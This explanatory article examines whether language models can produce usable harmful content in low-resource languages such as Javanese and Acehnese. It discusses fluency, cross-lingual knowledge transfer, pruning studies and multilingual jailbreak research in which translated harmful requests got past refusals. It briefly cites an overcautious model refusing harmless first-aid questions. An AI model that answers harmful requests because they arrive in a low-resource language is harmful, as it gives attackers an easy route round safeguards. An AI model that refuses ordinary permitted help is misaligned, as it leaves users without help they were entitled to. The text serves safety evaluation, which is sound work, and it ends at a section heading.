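# Can a language model that writes a language also produce harmful content in it?

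## Fluency, knowledge, competence and willingness

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write good English, and they also write many other languages, with very uneven success. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon or a false news story meant to start a panic, but the models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others. Anyone judging a model's safety therefore needs to know whether a model that can write a language can also produce content in it that would do real harm.

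A model that can write a language may or may not be able to produce harmful content in it. It may describe a procedure fluently but get it wrong, or get it right in sentences full of mistakes. Evaluators therefore cannot judge the danger from the quality of the prose, and have to measure each ability separately for each model and language.

### How a model comes by its languages

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. The model learns Swahili without being taught its grammar, and how well it does so depends on how much Swahili the collection contains and how much carries over from other languages.

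The amount of training text differs enormously between languages. Few developers publish a full count, but *MrBERT* (2026) gives one for a multilingual model that analyses text. Of its 6.11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 4.12 trillion are English, 638 million are Irish and 191 million are Occitan, so English has more than 21,000 times as many as Occitan. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for the software that cuts text into tokens, uses a training mixture with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil to imitate the imbalance in most real datasets. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, contain text in only about 4% of the world's 7,000 or so languages.

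Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive leans towards English, and developers have often trained their models on an even higher share of English. About 40% of the archive's documents are English, against about 90% of the training text for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports these figures and estimates the mix for newer open models whose makers do not disclose it. Takase and Honda had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages, assuming that an unprompted model uses languages in roughly the same proportions as its training data. They could check the method on Llama 2, where the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one fairly well. They estimated that the newer models' training data was also far more English than the web.

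Having less text in a language limits some abilities more than others, though. Takase and Honda compared models on tests in Japanese and found that scores on mathematics and general exam questions rose with the total amount of training across all languages, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese. The trend lines explain only about 60% of the variation, and the comparison covers only Japanese, which has plenty of text. If the pattern holds for other languages, a general procedure learned mostly from English could carry over into a language with little text, while knowledge of local people and disputes would carry over much less. How much carries over also depends on the model. On school mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 87% in English and 57% in Swahili. Its successor, Qwen3-32B, scored 96% and 74%, and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 96%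 and 84%.

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, comes after all this and covers fewer languages. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, looked at 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages. The published red-teaming results for Meta's Llama 3 cover eight languages, six of them rich in text. These counts date from the first half of 2025 and show what developers reported, which may be less than what they did.

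A narrow set of training languages matters because refusals spread only partly from one language to others. Yong and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that training a model to avoid abusive text in one language can improve its behaviour in others, but that refusal transfers less well. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that developers usually extend a model's abilities to a new language first, and that the safety work comes later and is less thorough. A model can therefore have enough text to learn to write a language but too little safety training to refuse in it.

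### Low-resource does not mean small

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. Javanese is the standard example. Lucas and colleagues put the number of Javanese speakers at 83 million, yet *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) reports only 0.6 million Javanese tokens, about the length of a few novels, in a multilingual corpus of 6.3 trillion. That is about one token in ten million. The corpus is some years old, but Javanese text remains scarce. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) lists Javanese among the few local languages of Indonesia with more than 10 megabytes of Wikipedia text, and it classes even that amount as tiny.

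Part of the reason is that Indonesian news sites mostly publish in Indonesian, the national language. People write Javanese on social media and in messages, but Lucas and colleagues point out that training collections lean towards formal web pages and leave most of that writing out. "Low-resource" therefore describes what a developer can easily collect, and is a poor guide to how many people a harmful text in the language could reach.

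### Four terms and one scalded hand

Suppose a parent in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, asks a chatbot in Acehnese what to do about a child's scalded hand. Four different things affect the answer.

Fluency means producing grammatical, natural text. It comes in degrees, as Sinanta and colleagues found when they asked native speakers to rate short texts from 1 to 5. The texts came from three commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini), none of them its maker's strongest. With a plain request for text on a topic, average ratings were as follows:

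| Language | Average fluency rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.8–5.0 |
| Javanese | 4.0–4.4 |
| Minangkabau | 3.4–3.6 |
| Acehnese | 2.6–3.1 |

In Acehnese, whole paragraphs were rated lower than five-word sentences, so a long answer about the scald would probably read worse than a one-line answer. The ratings also depended on the prompt. The models reached 3.9 to 4.3 in Minangkabau when they were given a list of dictionary words and a few sample texts, so even fluency can't be reduced to one fixed score for a model in a language. The raters judged only naturalness, so a well-written sentence recommending toothpaste for burns could have earned a 5.

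Knowledge means the facts and procedures a model can recall when asked in a given language. For the scald, these include holding it under cool running water for about twenty minutes and not using ice or butter. The language matters because the same model may list all of this when asked in English but miss half of it when asked in Acehnese.

Competence is the ability to use knowledge to complete a task in a given language. Here the task is to write instructions that a frightened parent could follow, with the steps in the right order, the time stated, and a warning about when to go to hospital. A model might answer single questions about water and ice correctly but still put the steps in the wrong order when it writes the full instructions. For harmful content, the corresponding tasks include writing a correct procedure or a persuasive article.

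Willingness means a model's readiness to attempt a harmful request instead of refusing it. The word describes behaviour, not wishes. A question about a scald is harmless, so a model should be willing to answer it, but an over-cautious model might reply only that it cannot give medical advice. The parent would then not know whether the model could have explained about the water. Similarly, an evaluator who gets a refusal to a harmful request does not know whether the model could have carried it out.

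Of two replies that do attempt an answer, one recommends toothpaste in elegant Acehnese. The other, in broken Acehnese with a few Indonesian words mixed in, says to hold the hand under cool water for twenty minutes. Only the second helps the child. Researchers who study harmful requests need to measure that difference. Here, usefulness means how far an answer would help someone reach a harmful goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The non-refusal rate is a cruder measure because it is the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse, whatever the quality of its answers. Few evaluators read Acehnese, so many rely on back-translation, in which they translate the model's answer into English and judge the translation.

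### Formal and functional competence

In cognitive science, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, and functional linguistic competence, the ability to use the language to get things done. Formal competence covers word forms, grammar and which words fit where. Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, including reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people have in mind. Fluency corresponds roughly to formal competence, while knowledge and competence, as defined above, both fall under functional competence.

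The motivation comes from evidence about the human brain. People with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. People with semantic dementia can still speak but lose basic facts, such as the colour of a pumpkin. Mahowald and colleagues take this as a warning against the common inference that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. The warning applies to harmful content because a model's ability to write good Javanese sentences is no evidence that the chemistry in them is sound.

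Mahowald and colleagues do not claim that functional competence is beyond language models. A model could in principle learn a great deal of human knowledge from text, because so much of it is written down. Their examples of failure, such as GPT-3's errors on three-digit sums, are out of date. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that later training has markedly improved models' reasoning.

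Hanna and colleagues also looked for the division inside five models. For each of ten tasks, half formal (grammatical) and half functional, they isolated a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task alone. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another. The two groups separated only when circuits were tested on tasks other than their own. Formal circuits then did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and functional circuits did better on other functional tasks than on formal ones. The evidence for two distinct kinds of mechanism inside a model is therefore mixed.

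*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes the argument from the brain, objecting that the distinction needs justifying and that separate brain mechanisms would not make language and thought separate things. *Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts its grounding in neuroscience, so an evaluator can leave that dispute open.

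A bigger difficulty is that the original argument is based mainly on English, where models had nearly mastered the form of the language but were uneven at everything else. In Acehnese the imbalance could well be reversed, with first-aid knowledge learned from English but too little Acehnese to express it. Mahowald and colleagues advise caution about extending their findings to languages without vast amounts of text. An evaluator can use the distinction to identify at least two possible causes of a bad answer, but not to predict which one applies. The distinction also does not cover willingness.

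### Willing or unwilling, able or unable

Here, a model is "able" to produce a given harm in a given language if it has enough knowledge and competence to produce something that works. A model may be willing or unwilling, and able or unable, which gives four combinations.

| | Able | Unable |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | The model attempts the request, and the answer would help someone do harm. | The model attempts the request, and the answer is wrong, incomplete or incoherent. |
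| **Unwilling** | The model refuses something it could have done. | The model refuses something it could not have done anyway. |

A model is dangerous in the sense used here only if it is both willing and able to produce harmful text that works. If a model is willing but unable, its safety training has failed and its non-refusal rate goes up, but the person asking gets nothing usable. An able model that refuses is safe as long as it keeps refusing. If a model is both unwilling and unable, its refusals prevent no harm, although they may look exactly like those of an able model.

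Real models do not fit neatly into these categories, because willingness and ability are both matters of degree. A model may be able to write a false rumour in Javanese but not a working laboratory procedure. A model that is willing but unable to produce harmful content in Javanese may also become able to if its developer improves its Javanese and leaves its safety training as it was.

The weak-generation argument is the claim that poor output in a language limits the harm an unsafe model can do in it. The argument runs as follows. A text does serious harm only if it is useful for the harmful end. To produce a useful text in a language, a model needs knowledge and competence in that language as well as willingness. Models have little knowledge or competence in low-resource languages because they have seen little text in them. Safety training is also weakest in these languages. Therefore,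 models are least able to fulfil harmful requests where they are most willing to attempt them, which limits the harm from missing refusals. Raaskov, Brauner and colleagues suggested in a 2023 hackathon report, *Alignment and capability of GPT4 in small languages*, that a model might be willing in small languages while its ability remained very limited.

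## Measuring what a model knows in a low-resource language

The weak-generation argument assumes that a model has little knowledge or competence in the language in question. An evaluator can check this with three tests. Native speakers rate the model's fluency. The evaluator then puts the same knowledge questions to the model in English and in the target language, and finally asks it to write something longer, such as a set of instructions. Harmless material works best for this, because a model rarely refuses a question about burns or car engines, so a wrong answer is fairly good evidence of inability. (Tests of hazardous knowledge also exist, but refusals complicate them.)

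### Three tests

For the fluency test, an evaluator can use the design from *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2026), which compared three models in Norwegian. Five hired native speakers compared the models' answers to 100 prompts. They saw the answers in pairs, 300 in all, and either picked the more fluent answer or declared a tie. The work took each rater 15 to 20 hours. The team chose prompts that called for long answers, since short ones give raters little evidence of fluency. This matters more in a language like Acehnese, where Sinanta and colleagues found that paragraphs read less naturally than single sentences.

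Comparing pairs shows which model is more fluent, but both could still write badly. To judge a single model, an evaluator can add texts by native speakers to the pairs, or ask for ratings on a fixed scale as Sinanta and colleagues did.

The second test needs questions that have the same answer in both languages. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, an account of a project to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, describes what happened when GPT-4 was asked how many people sit in parliament. In Icelandic, it gave the figure for Iceland, 63. In English, it replied that the number depended on the country, and listed Britain, Canada, India and Australia. Both replies are sensible, and an evaluator who marked the second one wrong would be measuring the model's assumptions about where the user lives. Both versions of the question therefore have to name the country.

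Because the questions are the same, the evaluator can also compare results question by question. If a model misses a question in both languages, it probably lacks the fact. Questions it answers correctly in English but wrongly in the target language are more informative.

But translated questions mostly cover topics that people write about in English. A model could do well on them and still have no knowledge of a local election or religious dispute, which it might need to write a false news story. To test for that knowledge, evaluators need questions written by people who know the place. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes such a test, which experts wrote to cover ten areas of knowledge in 12 Indian languages.

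The third test uses open-ended writing. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to recognise the correct answer and give its letter, without writing any of the language. To write instructions for treating a scald, it has to come up with each step itself, put the steps in order and find the words for them. An evaluator can list the facts that a good answer must contain, request the answer in both languages, and have someone who knows first aid and the language check each answer against the list, with fluency marked separately.

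An answer's language and content should be marked separately, because a single mark for quality can hide which of them is at fault. In an example from OpenAI's account, GPT-4 was asked whether parents in Iceland commonly let babies nap outdoors in prams. It answered in Icelandic that they do, particularly in spring and summer, and that parents should watch the weather and dress the child properly. A corrector fixed adjective endings, verb agreement and spelling, but left the content alone.

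### Correcting for guesses

Scores on multiple-choice tests look better than they are. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing and picks at random gets about 25% right. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

a = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

and solving for *k* gives

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

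Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 55% in the target language. These figures are only illustrative.

| | English | Target language |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (illustrative) | 90% | 55% |
| Calculation | (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75 | (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 |
| Corrected score | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Going by the raw scores, the model keeps about 61% of its English performance. After the correction, it keeps about 46%.

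The correction is rough, because a model can have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will score 50%, and the formula will count it as knowing a third of the answers when it knows none of them for certain. The formula also gives a negative result for scores below 25%. In a 2024 system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety, OpenAI gave results for several models on multiple-choice questions translated into African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, scored 80.3% in English and between 26% and 27.3% in Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, about what guessing would produce. In Amharic it scored 6.1%, which is too low for ignorance alone to explain. A likelier explanation is that many of its replies were not usable answers, so an evaluator should count unusable replies separately from wrong ones.

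### How large the gaps are

*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) reports a small parallel test in English, Latvian and Giriama. Latvian has about 1.75 million speakers and a moderate amount of digital text. Giriama is a Bantu language of the Kenyan coast with about 700,000 speakers, who mostly don't write it. The team drew 112 questions at random from MMLU, a widely used set of more than 15,000 four-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. A Latvian speaker corrected machine translations of the questions, but a native speaker had to translate them into Giriama because automatic systems repeatedly misidentified the language as Swahili.

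They tested six leading models from 2024. The last two columns of the table apply the correction for guessing to their results.

| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama | English, corrected | Giriama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 80.4% | 48.2% | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
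| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.9% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 75.9% | 46.4% | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 34.8% | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Average | 83.6% | 74.3% | 47.6% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

After the correction, the average model's score in Giriama is well under half its score in English. A model's English score is also a poor predictor of its scores in other languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B were less than a point apart in English but almost ten points apart in Latvian and in Giriama.

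With only 112 questions, the individual scores are imprecise. By Etori and colleagues' method, the 95% confidence interval for o1-preview in Giriama runs from about 55% to 73%, or from 0.40 to 0.63 after the correction. For Mistral Large 2, it runs from about 27% to 44%, so the model may have had almost no knowledge that it could use in Giriama. A margin of error of five points either way requires about 400 questions. MMLU is also public, so its English questions may have been in the models' training data, which would raise the English scores and exaggerate the gap. Translation errors could exaggerate it too, although correcting the Latvian ones raised scores by only three points on average.

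These models are two years old, and newer ones do much better in at least some languages with less text. The AI company Interfaze publishes results for its own model in *Multilingual Q&A*, using a version of MMLU in 14 languages. The test doesn't include English, so the table below uses Portuguese, the model's highest-scoring language, as the baseline.

| Language | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
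| Portuguese (Brazil) | 93.0% | 0.91 |
| Indonesian | 91.5% | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 90.4% | 0.87 |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 0.86 |
| Yoruba | 83.9% | 0.79 |

The figures come from a company with a product to sell, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the gap has nearly closed for Swahili and Bengali on questions of this kind. It has shrunk a great deal for Yoruba, although the model still gets more than twice as many questions wrong in Yoruba as in Portuguese. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing in Yoruba, but that was on a different test, so the comparison shows that models have improved in Yoruba but not by how much.

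Progress is uneven between models, as the Swahili mathematics scores from Takase and Honda showed, and the results for Yoruba and Swahili do not carry over to smaller languages. Yoruba and Swahili have tens of millions of speakers. Developers can routinely test their models in 14 languages, which include these two but not Giriama, Acehnese or Javanese. The Giriama scores from 2024 may well be out of date, given how much Yoruba scores have improved, but someone has to run the test again to get new ones, because they can't be estimated from the Yoruba scores.

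### One question in three stages

To answer a question in a language, a model has to understand the question, recall the relevant fact and put the fact into words. A low score doesn't show which of these stages failed. Models may not work through them in strict order, but separating them helps in tracing a failure.

If the parent in Aceh now asks in Acehnese how long to hold the scalded hand under the tap, the model may give bad advice for any of three reasons, which would all look the same to the parent. It may misunderstand the question, taking the word for "scald" to mean a rash. If it understands the question, it may fail to recall the twenty minutes that it would have given in English. If it recalls the twenty minutes, it may lack the Acehnese words to say so, and produce a garbled sentence or the wrong number.

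An evaluator can often tell them apart by changing one language at a time.

| Question in | Answer in | What a failure suggests, if the rows above went well |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | The model lacks the fact |
| Acehnese | English | It misunderstood the question, or could not recall the fact from an Acehnese question |
| English | Acehnese | It could not put the answer into words |

The second row leaves two possibilities open. Asking the model to translate the question into English helps tell them apart, because a good translation shows that it understood the question.

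Multiple-choice tests skip the last stage, writing in the language, because the answer is a letter. The Giriama scores therefore measure understanding and recall, not whether the models could write a paragraph of Giriama.

The first stage can be harder in some languages because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits their text into much smaller pieces. Infobae's *Usar IA en ciertos idiomas cuesta hasta 17 veces más* (2026) reports a comparison by CLEAR, a coalition for language equity in AI research. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a short English sentence came to 13 tokens. The same sentence came to 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic, where the tokenizer splits each letter into fragments. The script matters most. Asturian has few speakers, but it splits into relatively few tokens because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other large Romance languages. CLEAR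 was measuring cost, and a model can learn to understand finely split text, but a model that has seen little Amharic has few examples from which to learn how the fragments form words.

A model can also understand a language much better than it writes it. Samuel and colleagues used a model that wrote poor Norwegian to grade another model's answers during training. The grades were good enough to train a fluent model, as long as the grader understood Norwegian reasonably well. A model's clumsy writing in a language is therefore weak evidence that it can't follow a request in that language.

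### Does knowledge cross between languages?

Researchers have disagreed most about the second stage, recall. A model may store a fact once and be able to retrieve it from any language, or it may store what it read in English in a form that only English questions can retrieve. In the first case, anyone who can ask in Javanese can get a dangerous procedure that the model learned from English text. In the second, someone asking in Javanese could get it only if the model had also learned it from Javanese text.

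The clearest evidence that models store knowledge separately for each language comes from an artificial experiment. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained on two copies of the same language. Both copies had identical text, cut into identical pieces, but each used its own set of tokens, as if every book had been printed in two unrelated alphabets. Facts that a model learned from one copy largely failed to carry over to the other. Since the copies did not differ in grammar or culture, separate tokens alone were enough to prevent most of this transfer.

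A partial remedy supports this explanation. When the researchers translated text word by word so that two real languages shared their tokens, the models transferred much more knowledge from one to the other. Learning through the other language became up to 12.6% as efficient as learning from text in the language itself, which is still low but 14 times better than without the remedy. The models were small by current standards, with 360 million and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may transfer knowledge more easily.

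Real languages often share tokens, particularly when they use the same script. The name "Napoleon" looks the same in English and Indonesian but not in Amharic. If separate tokens are the main obstacle, knowledge should transfer more easily between languages that share a script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found this pattern in many reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The test questions covered local knowledge, which a model would mostly have learned in one language. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question and how well each model could read each language, the study found no statistically significant gap between languages that shared a script, but accuracy was 13% lower between languages with different scripts. Difficulty matching names across scripts caused part of this gap, and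 the study concludes that much of the gap may be easy to fix.

The Giriama results seem to contradict this, because Giriama uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, and yet the models lost 36 points on average. The models probably failed to understand many of the Giriama questions, a problem that the script study deliberately removed from its comparison. If so, a low score in a little-written language with a Latin alphabet may mean that the model has the knowledge but can't follow the question. Nobody has tested this in Giriama, but asking the models to translate the 112 questions into English would be a simple way to start.

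*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) questions the idea of a barrier more directly. It cites a growing number of studies which find that models represent the same meaning in much the same way across languages, and it examines the errors closely. For example, when asked in Hindi for a date concerning Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, the model answers 1992. If it didn't recognise the name in other languages, its answers there should be blind guesses, anywhere between 1500 BC and the present. Answers scattered around 1992 would suggest that the model can recall the fact, but unreliably.

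An evaluator can measure what a model knows by asking each question several times. A model that answers correctly in four attempts out of ten has the knowledge in some form, although a test with one attempt per question would usually mark it wrong. This matters a good deal for harmful requests because a person can ask again, though they would still need a way to tell which answers were right.

Most of this work studies how knowledge transfers from languages with plenty of text. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) studies transfer from other languages into English, and notes that transfer research has focused more on reasoning and linguistic knowledge than on facts. The direction matters for misinformation because a convincing rumour about a district in Aceh draws on local facts, and if the model learned those at all, it may have learned them from Indonesian or Acehnese text.

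On balance, the evidence suggests that large models share much of their knowledge across languages, though some is lost. The test scores are the strongest evidence. Very little Yoruba text covers the law, medicine and physics in MMLU, so a model that scores 84% in Yoruba must have learned most of the answers in other languages. The experiment with two copies of one language shows that sharing doesn't happen automatically, and the script study shows where it still falls short in current models. Neither supports assuming that a model can't use what it learned in English when it works in another language. For a language in the Latin alphabet that the model reads well, an evaluator should assume that knowledge of general procedures carries over until a test shows otherwise.

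A model can understand the question and find the fact, and still fail at the third stage. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models answer in other languages by translating internally, and that many of their failures occur in that last step, when the model may already have settled on the right answer. If the hypothesis holds for a given model and language, poor output greatly understates what the model knows, and the user could get the correct answer by asking for it in English or another large language.

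### Removing the parts that produce harmful answers

The evidence so far concerns ordinary facts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied harmful answers directly in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They disabled small parts of a model and observed what it could no longer do.

They began with a collection of harmful answers and estimated how much each parameter contributed to producing them. They took the parameters that contributed most, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero, a procedure known as pruning. The pruned parameters made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model, which has eight billion. Afterwards the models produced far less harmful content and did nearly as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The largest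 loss was in following instructions.

In one experiment, the team translated harmful requests into nine languages and kept English for comparison. An automatic classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high marks only to answers that complied and included specific, relevant content. These are the average scores before and after pruning:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
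|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.026 → 0.004 | 0.088 → 0.011 | 0.095 → 0.013 |
| Bengali | 0.083 → 0.004 | 0.033 → 0.012 | 0.032 → 0.013 |
| Javanese | 0.118 → 0.006 | 0.099 → 0.013 | 0.081 → 0.018 |
| Swahili | 0.120 → 0.009 | 0.099 → 0.019 | 0.131 → 0.049 |
| Average of all ten languages | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.064 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.017 |

Pruning lowered the score in every language and every model. The starting scores were low and had limited room to fall, so the team also ran a harder version in which the unpruned models complied more often. In that version, pruning cut the average score by more than 99% in all three models.

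Orgad and colleagues chose the parameters using harmful requests and answers in English. If a model used separate parameters for harmful answers in Javanese, disabling the ones chosen with English examples should have left those working. Instead, the Javanese scores fell by between 78% and 95%. A model therefore seems to need at least some of the same parameters to produce harmful answers in all ten languages.

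Some of the fall in Javanese and Swahili could come from extra refusals rather than lost ability, because the pruned models also refused more often, sometimes even when asked harmless questions about money. When the team stopped the pruned models from refusing in a separate experiment, the models' harmful output still fell sharply, and they often wrote incoherent text instead. The ten-language test did not include this step, so the share of the fall that comes from refusals in each language is unknown.

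Pruning also left much of the models' knowledge in place. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. Retraining them on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmful output, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but contained nothing usable. The same method could not remove general factual knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities. The shared component is therefore better described as a route from knowledge to harmful answers than as a store of dangerous facts.

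This result counts against the weak-generation argument. A model doesn't seem to need to learn a separate harmful skill from the scarce text in each low-resource language. It may need only enough Javanese to understand the request and word the answer. The three models are small and date from 2024, so the result needs checking on larger ones. It also needs checking on languages with less text than Javanese.

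### When fluency is the missing part

But a model sometimes can't write a language well enough for its knowledge to matter. GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote fluent English but poor Icelandic. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, tried to improve the model's Icelandic by training it further on 300,000 examples. According to OpenAI, the results were disappointing, and Miðeind's chief executive, Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, said the model couldn't produce grammatical or correct Icelandic.

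The account gives no test scores, and "grammatical or correct" covers facts as well as grammar. GPT-3 had trouble with both. When asked what Donald Duck is called in Icelandic, it made up a name meaning "Donaldi the Fool" instead of giving the real one, Andrés Önd. But whatever GPT-3 had learned from English text, it could not have used it to write a persuasive Icelandic article. For that model and that language, poor output limited the harm, even after a motivated team had done a large amount of extra training.

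The next models did better in Icelandic. GPT-4 got Donald Duck right, and its answer about babies in prams was sound apart from the grammar. It still made grammatical mistakes, wrote sentences that read like translations and got some cultural facts wrong. Miðeind then had 40 volunteers compare and correct GPT-4's answers, and used the corrections for further training. OpenAI reports that this method gives results with as few as 100 examples, where 300,000 had failed with GPT-3. The two methods differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Þorsteinsson said the larger model's general abilities had made much of the earlier work unnecessary. The Icelandic limit therefore lasted only until a better general model arrived, so an evaluator who finds that a model can't write a language has to repeat the fluency test on its successor.

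## Telling refusal from inability

The tests so far avoid refusals by using harmless questions. With harmful requests, an evaluator also has to work out whether a model refused or tried and failed.

Many studies report only a non-refusal rate. Often a program searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a failure of safety training. In a low-resource language, a reply without such a phrase could be any of the following:

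- a correct and complete answer
- an answer on the right topic that is too vague to use
- an answer to a different question
- the request repeated back, or words that make no sense
- a refusal in a wording or a language that the program does not look for

A response that isn't a refusal may still be wrong or incomplete, in which case it doesn't give someone all the help they asked for. A non-refusal rate of 50% could therefore come from a model that can help with half of all harmful requests, or from one that can help with none.

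Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that unsafe answers were more common in languages with less available text. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4 complied with harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in English, though they noted that its answers were less detailed. A non-refusal rate doesn't measure detail, so later researchers needed other measures.

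### A hackathon test of GPT-4

Raaskov and colleagues based their suggestion that a model might be willing but barely able on a 2023 hackathon test, which sorted answers more finely. They gave GPT-4 eight prompts in 13 languages and used Google Translate for both the prompts and the answers. One prompt asked the model for its name, to check that it could respond in the language. Five were discriminatory or misleading statements that it should have rejected, and two invited content that could spread hatred or encourage violence. Danish served as a check because the team included native speakers. The other 12 languages were smaller or had fewer speakers online, among them Burmese, Igbo, Aymara and Maori.

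Raaskov read the translated answers and gave each a code. His table adds up as follows:

| Code | Answers |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, as expected from GPT-4 in English | 46 |
| Neutral, off the point or odd but harmless | 19 |
| Plainly unaligned (harmful or prejudiced) | 5 |
| Nonsense that leans unaligned | 11 |
| Other nonsense | 12 |
| No answer, or an admission of not understanding | 11 |
| **Total** | **104** |

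(The text of the report mentions only four plainly unaligned answers. The table contains a fifth, in Akan.)

The failure rate for these 104 answers depends on what an evaluator counts as a failure. It is about 5% if only the plainly unaligned answers count, 15% if nonsensical answers that lean unaligned are included, and 38% if every answer that was neither acceptable nor neutral counts.

Even the five plainly unaligned answers are weak evidence of an ability to do harm. One, in Turkmen, was confused but hardly hateful. Invited to express hatred, GPT-4 listed five famous people and credited Nelson Mandela with ending the Second World War. Two others were in Aymara and Akan, languages in which GPT-4 had not given a coherent answer about its own name.

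Raaskov and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. They first write that they have demonstrated GPT-4's capability to generate harmful content in these languages. They end by suggesting that many answers made no sense because the model was willing but had very little ability. The answers fit the second conclusion much better. But even the willingness is uncertain, because a model that does not understand a hostile statement may repeat it, which looks like agreement.

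The test has other limits. One person did all the coding, and no native speaker checked any language except Danish. Google Translate could have garbled prompts or sensible answers, which may account for some of the nonsense. The prompts also required little skill. Agreeing with a prejudiced statement is far easier than writing a correct procedure or a persuasive article, and no prompt asked for a procedure. The test shows that refusals and failures need to be counted separately, but it gives little evidence of what GPT-4 could have done.

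### Counting irrelevant answers separately

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, made that separation on a larger scale. They translated a public set of harmful requests into high-resource and low-resource languages, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then labelled each answer as irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the request, harmful if it was on topic and contained harmful content, or harmless if the model recognised the intent and refused.

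From these groups they calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it measures how willing the model is to answer harmful requests that it seems to have understood. A second measure, the following rate, tracks how often the model understood. A refusal counts as following, because a model has to understand a request to refuse it for the right reason.

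| Languages | Harmful rate | Following rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high-resource languages | 0–2% | 98–100% |
| Nine low-resource languages | 25–38% | 65–82% |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% |
| Igbo | 38% | 72% |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% |

The low-resource languages average about 30% on the harmful rate and 74% on the following rate. (Shen and colleagues give different figures in their introduction, 35% and 80%.) These averages imply that of 100 requests in a typical low-resource language, about 26 got an irrelevant answer, 52 got a refusal, and 22 got an on-topic, harmful answer. The non-refusal rate would have been 48%, more than twice the share of harmful answers.

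Some of the 22 harmful answers may not have been useful, since an answer could count as harmful without being correct or complete. The sorting also relied on machine translation, and Shen and colleagues could not afford to have people check it. Still, GPT-4 gave on-topic harmful answers in these languages far more often than in French or German, so irrelevant answers explain only part of the rise in non-refusals.

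#### Does the cause lie in pre-training?

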